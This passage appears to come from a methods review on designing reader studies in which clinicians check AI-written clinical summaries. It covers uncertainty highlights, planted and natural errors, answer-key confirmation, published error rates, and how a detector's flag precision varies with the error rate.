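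*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a seeded-error design, with professional translators as the readers. In the main experiment, 24 translators corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as negated statements and changed numbers, before generating the highlights, so each highlighting method could mark or miss any of them. A quarter of the translators worked without highlights. The others had highlights based on a trained error detector, the translation model's own uncertainty, or the passages that earlier translators had agreed on changing. All of them had the English text beside the translation, much as a clinician has the source record.

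According to the paper, most of the planted errors were "correctly identified across all three highlight modalities". That could mean that the highlights covered the errors or that the translators corrected them, but neither reading gives separate results for marked and unmarked errors. With only six translators in each condition, separate results would rest on few observations anyway. This is still the right kind of experiment, and a clinical version would mainly need more readers and a record of which errors each reader saw highlighted.

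Highlighting did not make translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those who had highlights worked more slowly on biomedical text than they did later without them, some at half the speed. The same proportion worked faster on social media posts, some three times as fast. Passages with a larger share of highlighted text took longer to edit. Sarti and colleagues found only modest differences between highlights based on human corrections and those from software, which suggests that the accuracy of the highlights was not the main obstacle. Clinical summaries resemble the biomedical abstracts more than the social media posts, so a hospital shouldn't count on highlights to save time.

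### Laypeople answering medical questions

If people take a display of uncertainty as a sign that someone else has already checked the answer, they should look things up less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured this directly by recording what participants clicked. They recruited 192 American adults who had a university degree and did not work in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them correct and four wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

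The study randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions of the display. One showed only the answer. Another added a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third broke the answer into a diagram of its main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last shaded individual words in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. This version looks most like a flagged summary because it leaves much of the text pale.

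| Display | Agreed with the AI | Followed a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

Word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% on correct answers and from 52% to 57% on wrong ones. (The paper's table gives 47% and 58% for the wrong answers, which is also an increase.) A good warning would lower agreement with wrong answers and leave agreement with correct ones unchanged. The experiment was too small to reveal much about the wrong answers on their own, and the statistical test showed no sign that shading affected correct and wrong answers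 differently.

One plausible explanation is that participants took the pale words as endorsed by the system. GPT-4o mini was often confident when it was wrong, and the researchers deliberately kept such cases because they are typical. A confidently wrong answer would show little red, so a participant looking for red would find no reason to doubt it. Another explanation is that a system looks more honest when it displays its uncertainty. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants accepted or rejected the answer as a whole and nobody recorded which words they had relied on.

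The diagram of reasoning steps, by contrast, left agreement unchanged but reduced checking, as people followed links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarized all the key information. This is the closest evidence that people substitute a display of uncertainty for verification. Accuracy hardly changed (65% against 66%), possibly because the questions were too hard for a web search to help a layperson much. For a clinician, the equivalent would be not opening the source record. That could reduce accuracy more, because the right laboratory report usually gives a definite answer.

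Villavicencio and colleagues attribute these differences to how finely each display divides the uncertainty, but the displays also differed in other ways. The word shading came from token probabilities, while GPT-4o mini generated the other scores as part of its output, and the diagram of arguments gave readers new material as well as scores. It is therefore safest to attribute the effects only to these particular displays. Physicians may also respond differently because they know more and are answerable for what they sign, though the physicians with translation labels were also susceptible to a reassuring display.

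A long text may also contain more marks than anyone can follow up. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked long AI answers with limited time and effort. One version showed plain confidence cues. The other collected the doubtful content into a ranked list and gave reasons for doubt and possible next steps. Participants checked more efficiently with the second version and reported less workload. Both versions marked doubtful content, so the study can't show how either compares with unmarked text, but it suggests that the order in which readers take up the flags matters as well as their number.

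Before building the system, Mei and colleagues also interviewed 12 people and asked them to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in AI-written texts. The participants were suspicious of very specific details and of vague passages. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to doubt the whole passage and couldn't point to a particular claim. Unaided suspicion of this kind would do little to help readers find errors in a clinical summary, where nearly every line contains a specific dose, date or value and most of them are right.

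### What readers prefer

Developers often judge a display by asking people whether they like it, which is quicker than counting missed errors. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) took this approach in a survey of 104 employees of a technology company. Everyone saw the same AI answer to a question about Beyoncé's films, about half of which was wrong, and the Wikipedia paragraph it should have followed. Participants rated the answer first without marks and then in six designs that used colored backgrounds or numerical scores to show how well each word or phrase matched the source.

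Participants liked colored phrases best and found that this design made the answer easy to check. They also trusted the AI system more with the colors than without, even though the words were the same and half of them were wrong. It can be reasonable to trust a system more when it marks its own errors, but participants never had to find an error in the survey, so the results can't show whether the trust was deserved. The plain version also always came first, so participants had studied the same short answer repeatedly by the later ratings, which may have made it seem easier to check.

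One of the designs that Do and colleagues tested colored all of the text on a scale from red to green. Another colored only the parts with a score below 0.5. An error that the software misses looks like ordinary text in the second design, but in the first it turns green, which explicitly marks it as correct. A display that people enjoy using could therefore make d_u worse, but participants in this survey did not have to find errors.

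In studies that measured both preference and performance, the two did not always match. In the translation experiment, physicians who had quality labels rated their confidence in using them in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5. Those who had backtranslations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at 1.6, although backtranslation was much better at exposing the dangerous errors. Neither rating is high, and the two are not directly comparable because the groups were rating different things. Mehandru and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, in which feedback on translation quality could make travelers more confident without improving their performance.

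Programmers' opinions matched the usefulness of the highlights somewhat better. They rated the edit model's highlights 3.9 out of 7 and the low-probability highlights 2.9, consistent with the effect on their editing. But only 13 of the 30 ranked the tool with the edit model first, and 9 preferred the tool without highlights. Their comments suggest they were mostly ranking the quality of the code, which varied by task. An opinion survey about flagged summaries could mislead in the same way if the flagged summaries happened to be better written.

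The three clinicians who used CARE filled in a short survey after each of their two sessions. On average, they rated the helpfulness of the flags on unsupported statements 3.7 out of 5, the helpfulness of the omission flags 3.5, and their trust in the marks 3.8. Six responses from co-authors are weak evidence, but the clinicians rated the flags on unsupported statements slightly higher than the omission flags, even though the former had no visible effect on their editing.

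The physicians in the translation experiment were asked what they would want from a quality check. They most often chose a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant error categories. The explanation would help them check the translation. The simple indication is riskier, because a physician who can't read Chinese has no reason to look further when a bad translation is labeled "correct".

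## Making and checking the planted errors

To plant errors well, researchers need a summary that agrees with its source record everywhere except where they choose. They pick the records, generate the summaries, correct or log the errors already present, plant new errors from a written list of types, have independent clinicians confirm each one, and try the result on a few readers. Careless work at any step distorts the detection rate and can be mistaken for inattention by the readers.

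### Records and clean summaries

Studies often use MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified hospital records from Boston, because other teams can access it and repeat the work. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which used it to test software that checks clinical text against the record, reports that it has intensive-care notes but none from outpatient clinics or other hospital units. A reader working from such a record often can't confirm which dose a patient took at home. De-identification also leaves gaps in the text. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarized 100 emergency visits, and its most common invention was a filler for words that de-identification had removed (15 cases). Simulated records avoid both problems, but they are usually shorter and tidier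 than real ones, so errors in them are probably easier to find.

Readers should see exactly the record that the model received. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent dosing error in a summary from a cancer-care app. The medication data the clinician expected had never reached the model. An answer key based on that clinician's rating would have listed a dosing error when the real fault was a missing data feed.

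Researchers also need to look for natural errors, the ones the model made itself. Only 33 of GPT-4's 100 emergency summaries had none, and although newer models probably do better, their summaries can't be assumed to be error-free. A reader who catches an unrecorded natural error appears to have raised a false alarm. Finding these errors takes a lot of clinicians' time. For VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements three times each, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, three clinicians would need a combined total of more than three and a half hours to check a summary of 30 statements. Researchers can then correct the errors they find, or leave some in place and list them to compare how often readers catch natural and planted errors in the same text.

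### A written list of error types

Without a written list, people tend to plant the errors that come to mind most easily, such as wrong doses. Williams and colleagues separate inaccuracies, where the source contains the correct value, from hallucinations, where it doesn't. An inaccuracy takes less work to refute because one passage in the record is enough, whereas a reader who doubts an invented appointment has to search the whole record to confirm that it isn't there.

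The table gives one example of each of five types of error. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted the dose error for an interpreter in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. The other four are natural errors from the emergency summaries, the cancer-care app and *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records.

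| Type | Correct version | Wrong version | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Two extra-strength Tylenol every 6 hours | Every 4 hours | The clinician's instruction |
| Negation | Negative HINTS test (an eye examination for dizzy patients that helps detect stroke) | Positive HINTS test | The examination findings |
| Date or status | Chemotherapy appointment completed | Appointment upcoming | The appointment log |
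| Attribution | Metformin increased because the patient tolerated the starting dose | Increased because diabetes control was worsening | The reasoning in the clinic note |
| Invented follow-up | No specialist follow-up mentioned | Follow-up with rheumatology and neurology | A search of the whole record |

The attribution error may be the hardest of these to catch. The patient does have diabetes and the dose did go up, so a reader who checks both facts will find them in the record and may not notice that the stated reason is wrong. The Tylenol error is easier to catch than it looks. Two extra-strength tablets every four hours come to 6 grams a day, well over the usual limit of 4, so a reader who knows the limit can catch the error without checking the record.

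The mix of planted error types should match the errors made by the tool under study, since models differ in the kinds of errors they make. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced 83% of the hallucinations in capable models' general-purpose summaries to distortion of the supplied text, whereas invention was much more common than distortion in the emergency summaries.

The list also needs rules about what isn't an error. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) counts unsupported, contradicted or medically wrong statements as errors, but allows the general advice that patient summaries often include. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a medical inference is not a fabrication. Experts will disagree about general advice and medical inferences, so both are poor places to plant an error.

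### Errors written by clinicians

Clinicians who write the errors themselves control the place, type and correct wording of each one. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build a test for software that finds errors in clinical notes. Four medical students altered 244 real notes from hospitals in Washington state, putting one error in each. A program marked the medical terms in the note, and the student replaced one with a similar but distinct term, either their own or one suggested by software. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it.

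The written justification is worth copying. The two contradictions suit MEDEC, whose software is given only the note, but they would spoil a study of summary checking because a careful reader could find the error without opening the source record. In such a study, the contradicting evidence should appear only in the source record.

For other MEDEC cases, annotators inserted a wrong answer from a medical exam question into the question's text. This sometimes produces an error that is a matter of opinion. In one text, a 50-year-old woman with heartburn and anemia has a test for hidden blood in her stool, and the answer key's correction is to refer her for an endoscopy. The two doctors who checked this text for errors may both have read it carefully, but one marked it as correct and the other proposed testing for human papillomavirus. MEDEC's five error types (diagnosis, management, treatment,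 drug therapy and causal organism) come from board exams and mostly test medical judgment, so they are of limited use for summaries, where the question is whether the text matches the record.

### Errors inserted by a language model

A language model can plant hundreds of errors with little effort and in the same style as the rest of an AI summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) used one to add unsupported diagnoses to hospital records and tested whether other models would repeat them. To make the control version, the model rephrased a passage without changing its meaning. It then added to the rephrased passage a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an open possibility. Both versions contain the model's phrasing, so the rephrasing can't explain a difference in results. A reader study can make the correct and erroneous versions of a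 sentence in the same way.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the insertions and found that only 14 were genuine errors, meaning open possibilities that the record didn't support. At that rate, researchers would need to generate about 17 insertions to get 10 genuine errors. The team had chosen the diagnoses by billing code, which may explain many of the failures. Using a model to choose diagnoses from the full record might produce fewer invalid insertions, but a clinician would still have to check each one.

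### Natural errors and errors planted upstream

Natural errors are the most realistic, but they are slow to collect. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, gathered ten physicians' written comments on 147 chart summaries, and reviewers coded only five comments as reporting hallucinated or erroneous information. This method also collects only errors that somebody noticed, so it probably misses the ones that are hardest to spot. Once researchers have confirmed a natural error, though, they can flag it for some readers and not others, as they would with a planted error.

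*Mycelium* (2026), a review of test sets for hallucination detection, describes a middle approach it calls semi-natural, in which researchers set up conditions that lead the model to make errors itself. Rabotin and colleagues did something close to this with two AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes in total. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. The scribes reproduced 80% and 100% of the mistakes in relaying the patient's words, but 30% and 20% of those in relaying the clinician's, perhaps because they could use the clinician's original English.

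A reader study can do the equivalent by changing the record before the model summarizes it and then giving the reader the unchanged record. All the wording is then the model's own. But researchers lose control over which errors appear in the summary (nearly half of the interpreter's mistakes never reached the notes). They also lose control over how an error affects the rest of the summary, since a model given a record of a worse disease may also write a different plan.

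Researchers can also create errors by changing the record after the summary is written and leaving the summary as it is. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) describes this method for a chatbot that summarizes arguments on disputed questions. If researchers remove an argument from the source list, the chatbot's existing sentence about it becomes unsupported. If they add an argument, the existing answer has an omission. This is harder with a patient's record, because one diagnosis may appear in a dozen notes and researchers have to change all of them.

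### Whether planted errors are easier to spot

For software that detects errors, planted errors clearly differ from natural ones. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that synthetic errors did not match the mix of errors that summarizing models made, and that detectors trained on synthetic errors did poorly on real ones. That study used news articles and the models of 2021. A different mix of errors also isn't necessarily easier to detect. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends synthetic errors on the grounds that natural ones are scarce during development and that some synthetic ones are tricky enough to pass for natural.

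Software seems to find planted errors easily partly because of their wording. In the chatbot experiment, a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.77 at finding planted hallucinations, but 0.68 after the team paraphrased the source. Human readers may also notice when a sentence doesn't match its surroundings. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often clinicians catch planted and natural errors. A study that relies on planted errors should therefore include a few recorded natural ones of similar type and severity, and report the two detection rates separately.

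### One error in several versions

Kahl and colleagues single out one error as a danger to patients. According to their discussion, a chart summary replaced "moderate" with "severe" in describing a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. But according to the physician's comment printed in the same paper, the cardiology note used "severe" and the summary used "moderate". A false "severe" could send a patient towards a valve operation they don't need, while a false "moderate" could delay one they do.

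Suppose the stenosis is actually moderate. In an invented record, the cardiologist wrote "moderate aortic stenosis" in the latest note and planned another echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound) in two years. The most recent scan showed a mean pressure gradient of 28 mmHg across the valve, where 40 or more usually counts as severe. The ratings in the table are guesses that a pilot study would have to test.

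| Sentence in the summary | Where the contradicting evidence is | Likely difficulty with no flag |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe aortic stenosis, mean gradient 28 mmHg" | In the sentence itself | Easy for a cardiologist, harder for others |
| "Severe aortic stenosis, repeat echocardiogram in two years" | In the sentence, but less plainly | Fairly easy for a cardiologist |
| "Severe aortic stenosis, referred for valve replacement" | In the latest cardiology note, and no referral anywhere | Medium, since there are two errors to notice |
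| "Severe aortic stenosis" | In the latest cardiology note | Medium |
| "Severe aortic stenosis", with the latest note changed to "aortic stenosis, stable" | Only in the old echocardiogram report | Hard |
| "Aortic stenosis, possibly severe" | In the latest cardiology note | Hard, and open to argument |

The plain version, "Severe aortic stenosis", is the best starting point. It differs from the correct statement by one word, looks ordinary, and can be settled by checking one other document. Adding the gradient would make the task test knowledge of cardiology. Adding "possibly" would make the sentence harder to call wrong, so independent clinicians may refuse to confirm it as an error.

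The plausibility of an error also depends on the patient. Severe aortic stenosis would be plausible in an 85-year-old with a loud murmur. One of the MEDEC texts contains a false diagnosis of aortic stenosis in a 23-year-old who had no murmur and had collapsed while pitching in a baseball game. Both doctors corrected it to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, using the text alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the diagnosis and added a murmur to fit it. When the only evidence against a statement is another statement in the same text, it may not be obvious which one to change.

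Researchers can edit the record, without changing the summary sentence, to vary how far the reader has to look for the evidence. If the latest note contains only "aortic stenosis, stable", the reader has to find the old echocardiogram report and may have to interpret the gradient. The antibiotic dose that most trainees missed in the Oregon simulations posed a similar problem.

Harm is difficult to vary on its own. The referral for valve replacement makes the error more dangerous, but it also gives the reader a second thing to question. It is better to keep the sentence and change the patient's situation. A false "severe" could lead the anesthetist to postpone a hip operation due next week, but it matters very little if the patient is in hospice care. A clinician who doesn't know the study's results should rate the potential harm of every planted error. Williams and colleagues used a scale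 from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* used one from 0 to 5 for the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it.

### Omissions

If the summary leaves out the aortic stenosis, there is no sentence to highlight, so the system has to mark the passage in the source record, as CARE does, or show a separate notice such as "The record mentions aortic stenosis, but the summary does not". Anyone who reads the notice learns of the omission, but a mark in the record helps only readers who open the record and reach the right page. A study that used notices for omissions and colored text for wrong statements would be comparing two displays as well as two kinds of error, so it should report a detection rate for each kind.

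To plant an omission, researchers have to delete both the sentence that states a fact and any other traces of that fact. A summary that omits the stenosis but keeps "repeat echocardiogram in two years" still contains a clue. Researchers can check a wrong statement against the record, but an omission is an error only if the missing fact belonged in the summary. Before showing the summary to several clinicians, researchers can ask them to list what it must include, and then delete only facts that all of them listed. The findings that GPT-4 left out of the emergency summaries included a heart murmur, a cut on the patient's left side and concern about a Tylenol overdose. All three may belong in a summary, but clinicians would probably agree most readily on the overdose.

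Some errors fall between omissions and wrong statements. In the interpreter study, the clinician told the patient not to use a steroid cream for more than 10 days, and the interpreter left out the limit. One scribe's note recorded the prescription without the limit, and a flag can still go on that sentence. In another consultation, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well, and one scribe's note falsely stated that there were "no other hearing problems". Rabotin and colleagues counted such denials as carried-over errors, and without them the two scribes' totals fall from 55% to 45% and from 60% to 55%. Researchers need a rule for these cases before they plant errors in a reader study. For example, they could count an error as an omission only if no remaining sentence is false or incomplete without the missing fact.

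Kahl and colleagues assert that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. They didn't test this, and their physicians commented on missing information 46 times, far more often than on false statements. The claim is still plausible for unflagged omissions, because the reader has no hint of what to look for and has to read the record and compare it with the summary.

### Confirming the answer key

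The VeriFact labels indicate how often clinicians agree about statements in a summary. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's notes and labeled it Supported, Not Supported (which included partly supported) or Not Addressed. On short single-fact statements from AI-written summaries, they agreed 88.5% of the time, but most of those statements were sound, and sound statements are easy to agree about. Where at least one clinician had chosen Not Supported, agreement was 34.0% and Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09 (0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect).

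Agreement drops partly because the selection leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted, but 34% is still very low. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%. If the published percentage is an average over pairs, as it usually is for this statistic, two-to-one splits alone would produce about the same figure, so statements that all three called Not Supported must have been rare.

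Chung and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote. When all three clinicians chose different labels, two more labeled the statement, and if those two disagreed, a third joined them to discuss it until they reached consensus. Their final paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the matching data release, which has 13,070 statements, slightly fewer than the 13,290 behind these agreement figures.

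A majority vote gives every statement a label, but it is a weak standard for a planted error. Suppose one clinician in three would accept the altered sentence even with the relevant page of the record open. A detection rate of 67% would then be about the best readers could do, and it would be wrong to blame the misses on inattention. Researchers can be stricter because they choose what to plant. They can give checkers a mix of altered and unaltered sentences without revealing which is which, and keep an error only if every checker independently rejects the altered version and accepts the original. This removes most of the doubt about planted errors but not about the other statements, so when a reader objects to an unaltered sentence, someone should check it before counting the objection as a false alarm.

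The strict rule excludes the ambiguous errors that clinicians meet in practice, so the remaining errors are probably easier to catch.

### Piloting and signs of bad seeding

A small group of clinicians who took no part in the planting should first read the summaries without highlighting. If all of them catch an error, highlighting it can't improve detection. If none of them do, highlighting can still help, but the error can't be used to test whether highlighting makes readers less alert, because the detection rate is already zero. A pilot can screen out only these extremes. When 3 of 10 readers catch an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With only two or three readers, a pilot would also miss differences between readers. The two MEDEC doctors were about equally good at judging whether a student-altered note contained an error (76% and 77% correct), but when they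 also had to identify the sentence, they scored 42% and 71%.

A badly planted error may stand out by its style, for example because the sentence is longer than its neighbors or uses a term found nowhere else in the summary. To check, researchers can show the summary to people with no medical training and ask which sentence was changed. If they do better than chance, the wording reveals the error. Length can have an effect even when the style matches. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, summarizing models repeated fewer of the diagnoses that a second model had inserted, apparently because its insertions were shorter. Human readers may also respond to length.

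Another sign is that clinicians can find the error without the source record. Researchers can check this by giving a few clinicians only the summary and asking them to mark anything wrong. Errors that they reliably mark, like the Tylenol schedule or the 23-year-old's aortic stenosis, test medical knowledge or proofreading. Some natural errors are also like this, so a study may keep a few, but it should label them and analyze them separately.

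Planted errors may also be too trivial. One of the interpreter's scripted mistakes added "a little lemon" to advice about honey and a humidifier, and another changed "three months" to "more than three months". A clinician who notices either may sensibly leave it alone and be scored as having missed it. Natural errors are often this minor. Those in the GPT-4 emergency summaries averaged 0.57 on the seven-point harm scale, and only three scored 4 or more. Planted errors that matched this average would mostly measure how much readers care about small slips, but using only grave errors would make the test unlike clinicians' normal review work. Most planted errors should therefore be serious enough that a careful clinician would correct them before signing, and the published results should include each error's harm rating.

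## Choosing the error rate and the pattern of flags

Once researchers have a set of confirmed errors, they have to decide how many summaries will contain one and which sentences to flag. These choices affect each other, because a larger share of a detector's flags are false when errors are rarer.

### Measured base rates

Published base rates for AI-written notes and summaries run from about 1% to more than 90%, largely because researchers count different things. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted sentences. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes that a language model had written from primary care consultations, and found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). The notes also wrongly left out 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences. On average, each note had 0.42 unsupported sentences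 and 3.8 omissions. The doctors classed 84 of the unsupported sentences and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or management if uncorrected. This is about 0.8 major errors per note.

The 1.47% is an average over 18 versions of the prompt and workflow, whose hallucination rates varied widely. When the team had the model extract the facts from the transcript before writing, 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total. A structured prompt without that step produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes.

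The two studies describe a similar density of errors, although the census of three commercial AI scribes by Fox and colleagues sounds far more alarming, with at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The census's 618 findings include repeats. Depending on how the team grouped them, they amount to between 265 and 529 distinct errors, or 0.5 to 0.9 per note. The share of notes with a failure also varied with the product, from 21% to 42%, and with the consultations used, from 14% on one invented set to 43% on recorded British ones. The products had no patient record to draw on, so they sometimes made up a name, sex or date that a hospital system might have filled in. Without these errors, the overall rate is 24.8%.

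Two other estimates come from physicians who rated drafts during their normal work. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health rated 356 of their own notes in the summer of 2024. They reported omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and remarks from the visit that the software had misattributed or included by accident in 9.3%. They thought 19 notes (5.3%) had an error that risked serious harm.

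Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot in 2025 of MedAgentBrief, a tool that sent physicians a draft discharge summary for each of their patients every morning. Of 100 drafts that the physicians rated, 25% had omissions, 20% had inaccuracies and 2% had hallucinations. Because a draft can have more than one kind of error, between 25% and 47% of the drafts had at least one. The physicians considered 88 of the drafts harmless and one likely to cause moderate harm because it omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers judged that this draft posed no risk.

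Both pilots could count only the errors that physicians noticed, so their rates are probably too low. If the physicians noticed half of the errors, the true number is twice the reported one. Stanford's figures may also be low because the physicians had chosen to use 88 of the 100 rated drafts.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate | Errors per note or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with unsupported content | 1.47% | 0.42 |
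| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 3.45% | 3.8 |
| Bedi and colleagues | Unsupported sentences in hospital-course summaries | 6.1% | About 1 |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with at least one verified failure | 31.3% | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | Notes with an error of serious potential harm | 5.3% | 0.06 |
| Stanford University | Summaries with omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations | 25%, 20% and 2% | At least 0.47 |

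Some published rates count the people who report errors rather than the documents that contain them. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations. A clinician who saw one hallucination in 300 notes would count towards that 47%, so researchers can't use it to set an error rate.

Studies differ as much in what they count as serious as in what they count as an error. Under Fox and colleagues' severity rubric, 77% of the census findings were critical, but two filters had already removed most of the trivial ones. The physicians at UC Davis put 16% of the errors they reported in the scale's top two harm grades. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, uses Asgari and colleagues' definition of "major" and classes 10 of 19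 hallucinations (53%) as major, close to the 44% in Asgari and colleagues' larger study. But it found only one omission, whereas omissions outnumbered hallucinations nine to one in the larger study.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports the lowest share of serious errors. Its reviewers counted 2.91 errors per summary in text by a model that Practical Reviews identifies as ChatGPT-4, and judged that about 2% of those errors could cause permanent harm or worse. The analysis dates from July 2024, so it is a poor basis for planning a study of current tools. The average of 1.82 errors in physicians' summaries is still relevant, because readers who come to a study from ordinary practice aren't used to flawless text.

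It is safest to base the error rate on an audit of the tool under study, done by clinicians who did not write or sign the notes. They should report the rate as errors per summary at a stated level of harm, because this determines how many errors a reader meets in a session.

### What a realistic rate costs

An error reading is one reader's review of one summary that contains an error. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, researchers need 5,000 reviews in each arm (a group of readers working under one condition) to get 100 error readings. At 25%, they need 400 per arm.

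| Summaries with a serious error | Reviews per arm for 100 error readings | Reading time per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 950 hours |
| 5.3% | About 1,900 | 360 hours |
| 25% | 400 | 76 hours |
| 100% | 100 | 19 hours |

The times are based on 11.4 minutes per review, the average without flags in the clinician study by Bedi and colleagues. Checking a long hospital record would take longer.

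Unflagged errors, which matter most here, are even rarer. If the detector flags 85.7% of errors, about 14 in every 100 error readings involve an unflagged error. Collecting 100 such readings would take roughly 35,000 reviews per arm at the 2% error rate and 2,800 at the 25% rate, so researchers may want to leave more errors unflagged than the real detector would.

Existing experiments avoid this problem by using a high error rate. In the study of drafted patient messages, 22% of the drafts contained errors, so 80 of the physicians' 360 replies involved a draft with errors. At a 2% rate, about seven would have.

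### Enriched sessions, mostly clean sessions, or both

Suppose a team has 50 readers per arm and wants to show each reader two serious errors. An enriched session includes the two errors in a set of eight summaries and takes about an hour and a half. A mostly clean session includes them in a set of 40, which matches the 5% rate that the physicians at UC Davis reported but takes each reader more than seven and a half hours. Both designs produce 100 error readings per arm, so the extra 32 summaries per reader only make the session more realistic.

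That realism may be worth the extra effort. Detection may be higher in the enriched session because of the prevalence effect, and a reader who has found errors in the second and fifth summaries has good reason to read the sixth with suspicion. The clean summaries also make it possible to measure how much time readers spend on sound text and how often they change it unnecessarily. Eight summaries would give poor estimates of both.

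Clean summaries also take time to prepare. At the pace of the VeriFact labeling described earlier, three clinicians would need about two hours of combined time to check every statement in a 17-sentence summary, or about 80 hours for 40 summaries. The team only has to do this once, however many readers take part.

Enrichment can also mean planting several errors in one summary. This is the cheapest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret because a reader who finds one error may stop looking or start to distrust the rest of the page. Planting only one error per summary avoids this problem.

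A third option is to randomly assign readers to a low or high error rate and compare how often the two groups catch the same errors. Both groups should read the same number of summaries, so that the low-rate readers aren't also more tired. For example, everyone could read 40 summaries with the same two serious errors in the same positions, and the high-rate group could have eight more serious errors in the other summaries. If both groups catch the two shared errors about equally often, the team has some reason to trust cheaper enriched studies of the same task. If the low-rate group catches them less often, the difference is a direct estimate of how much an enriched study overstates detection.

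This design needs 4,000 reviews per arm, with 50 readers at each rate. Few teams will manage it, because it costs most of what running the whole study at 2% would. A team that can afford only one rate should probably plant serious errors in about a quarter of its summaries, and report that this is around five times the rate physicians reported at UC Davis. A 5% rate would be realistic, but a study with only a quarter of the readers it needs at that rate could not answer the question.

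### Taking the flags from a real detector

CARE is a useful model for the flags because Bedi and colleagues published enough figures to reconstruct the pattern a reader would see. On average, a 17-sentence hospital-course summary contains roughly one unsupported sentence and gets 2.3 flags, about 0.9 of them true and 1.4 false, which gives the 39% precision worked out earlier. The same calculation gives a precision of about 28% for clinic visit notes and 22% for radiology reports.

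These figures rely on GPT-5's labels. If CARE flags its usual 13.5% of sentences, its precision on the 228 hospital-course sentences where the two clinicians often disagreed would be about 32% by one clinician's labels and 19% by the other's.

Precision also changes the most when researchers change the error rate. CARE's 1.4 false flags per summary mean that 8.8% of supported sentences are flagged. If that share and recall stay the same, the pattern of flags in a 17-sentence summary varies with the error rate as follows.

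| Unsupported sentences | Errors per summary | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 1.47% | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 13% |
| 6.1% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 71% |

At the 1.47% error rate that Asgari and colleagues measured, the detector's precision would fall to 13%. That rate is equivalent to one error in every four summaries of this length, as suggested above for an enriched study. A team that removed the natural errors, planted errors at that rate and ran the detector would show its readers about seven false flags for every true one. At one error in 20 summaries, readers would see about 35 false flags for every true one, and many would stop looking at the flags. A team that planted three or four errors in every summary would make the detector look much more trustworthy than it is.

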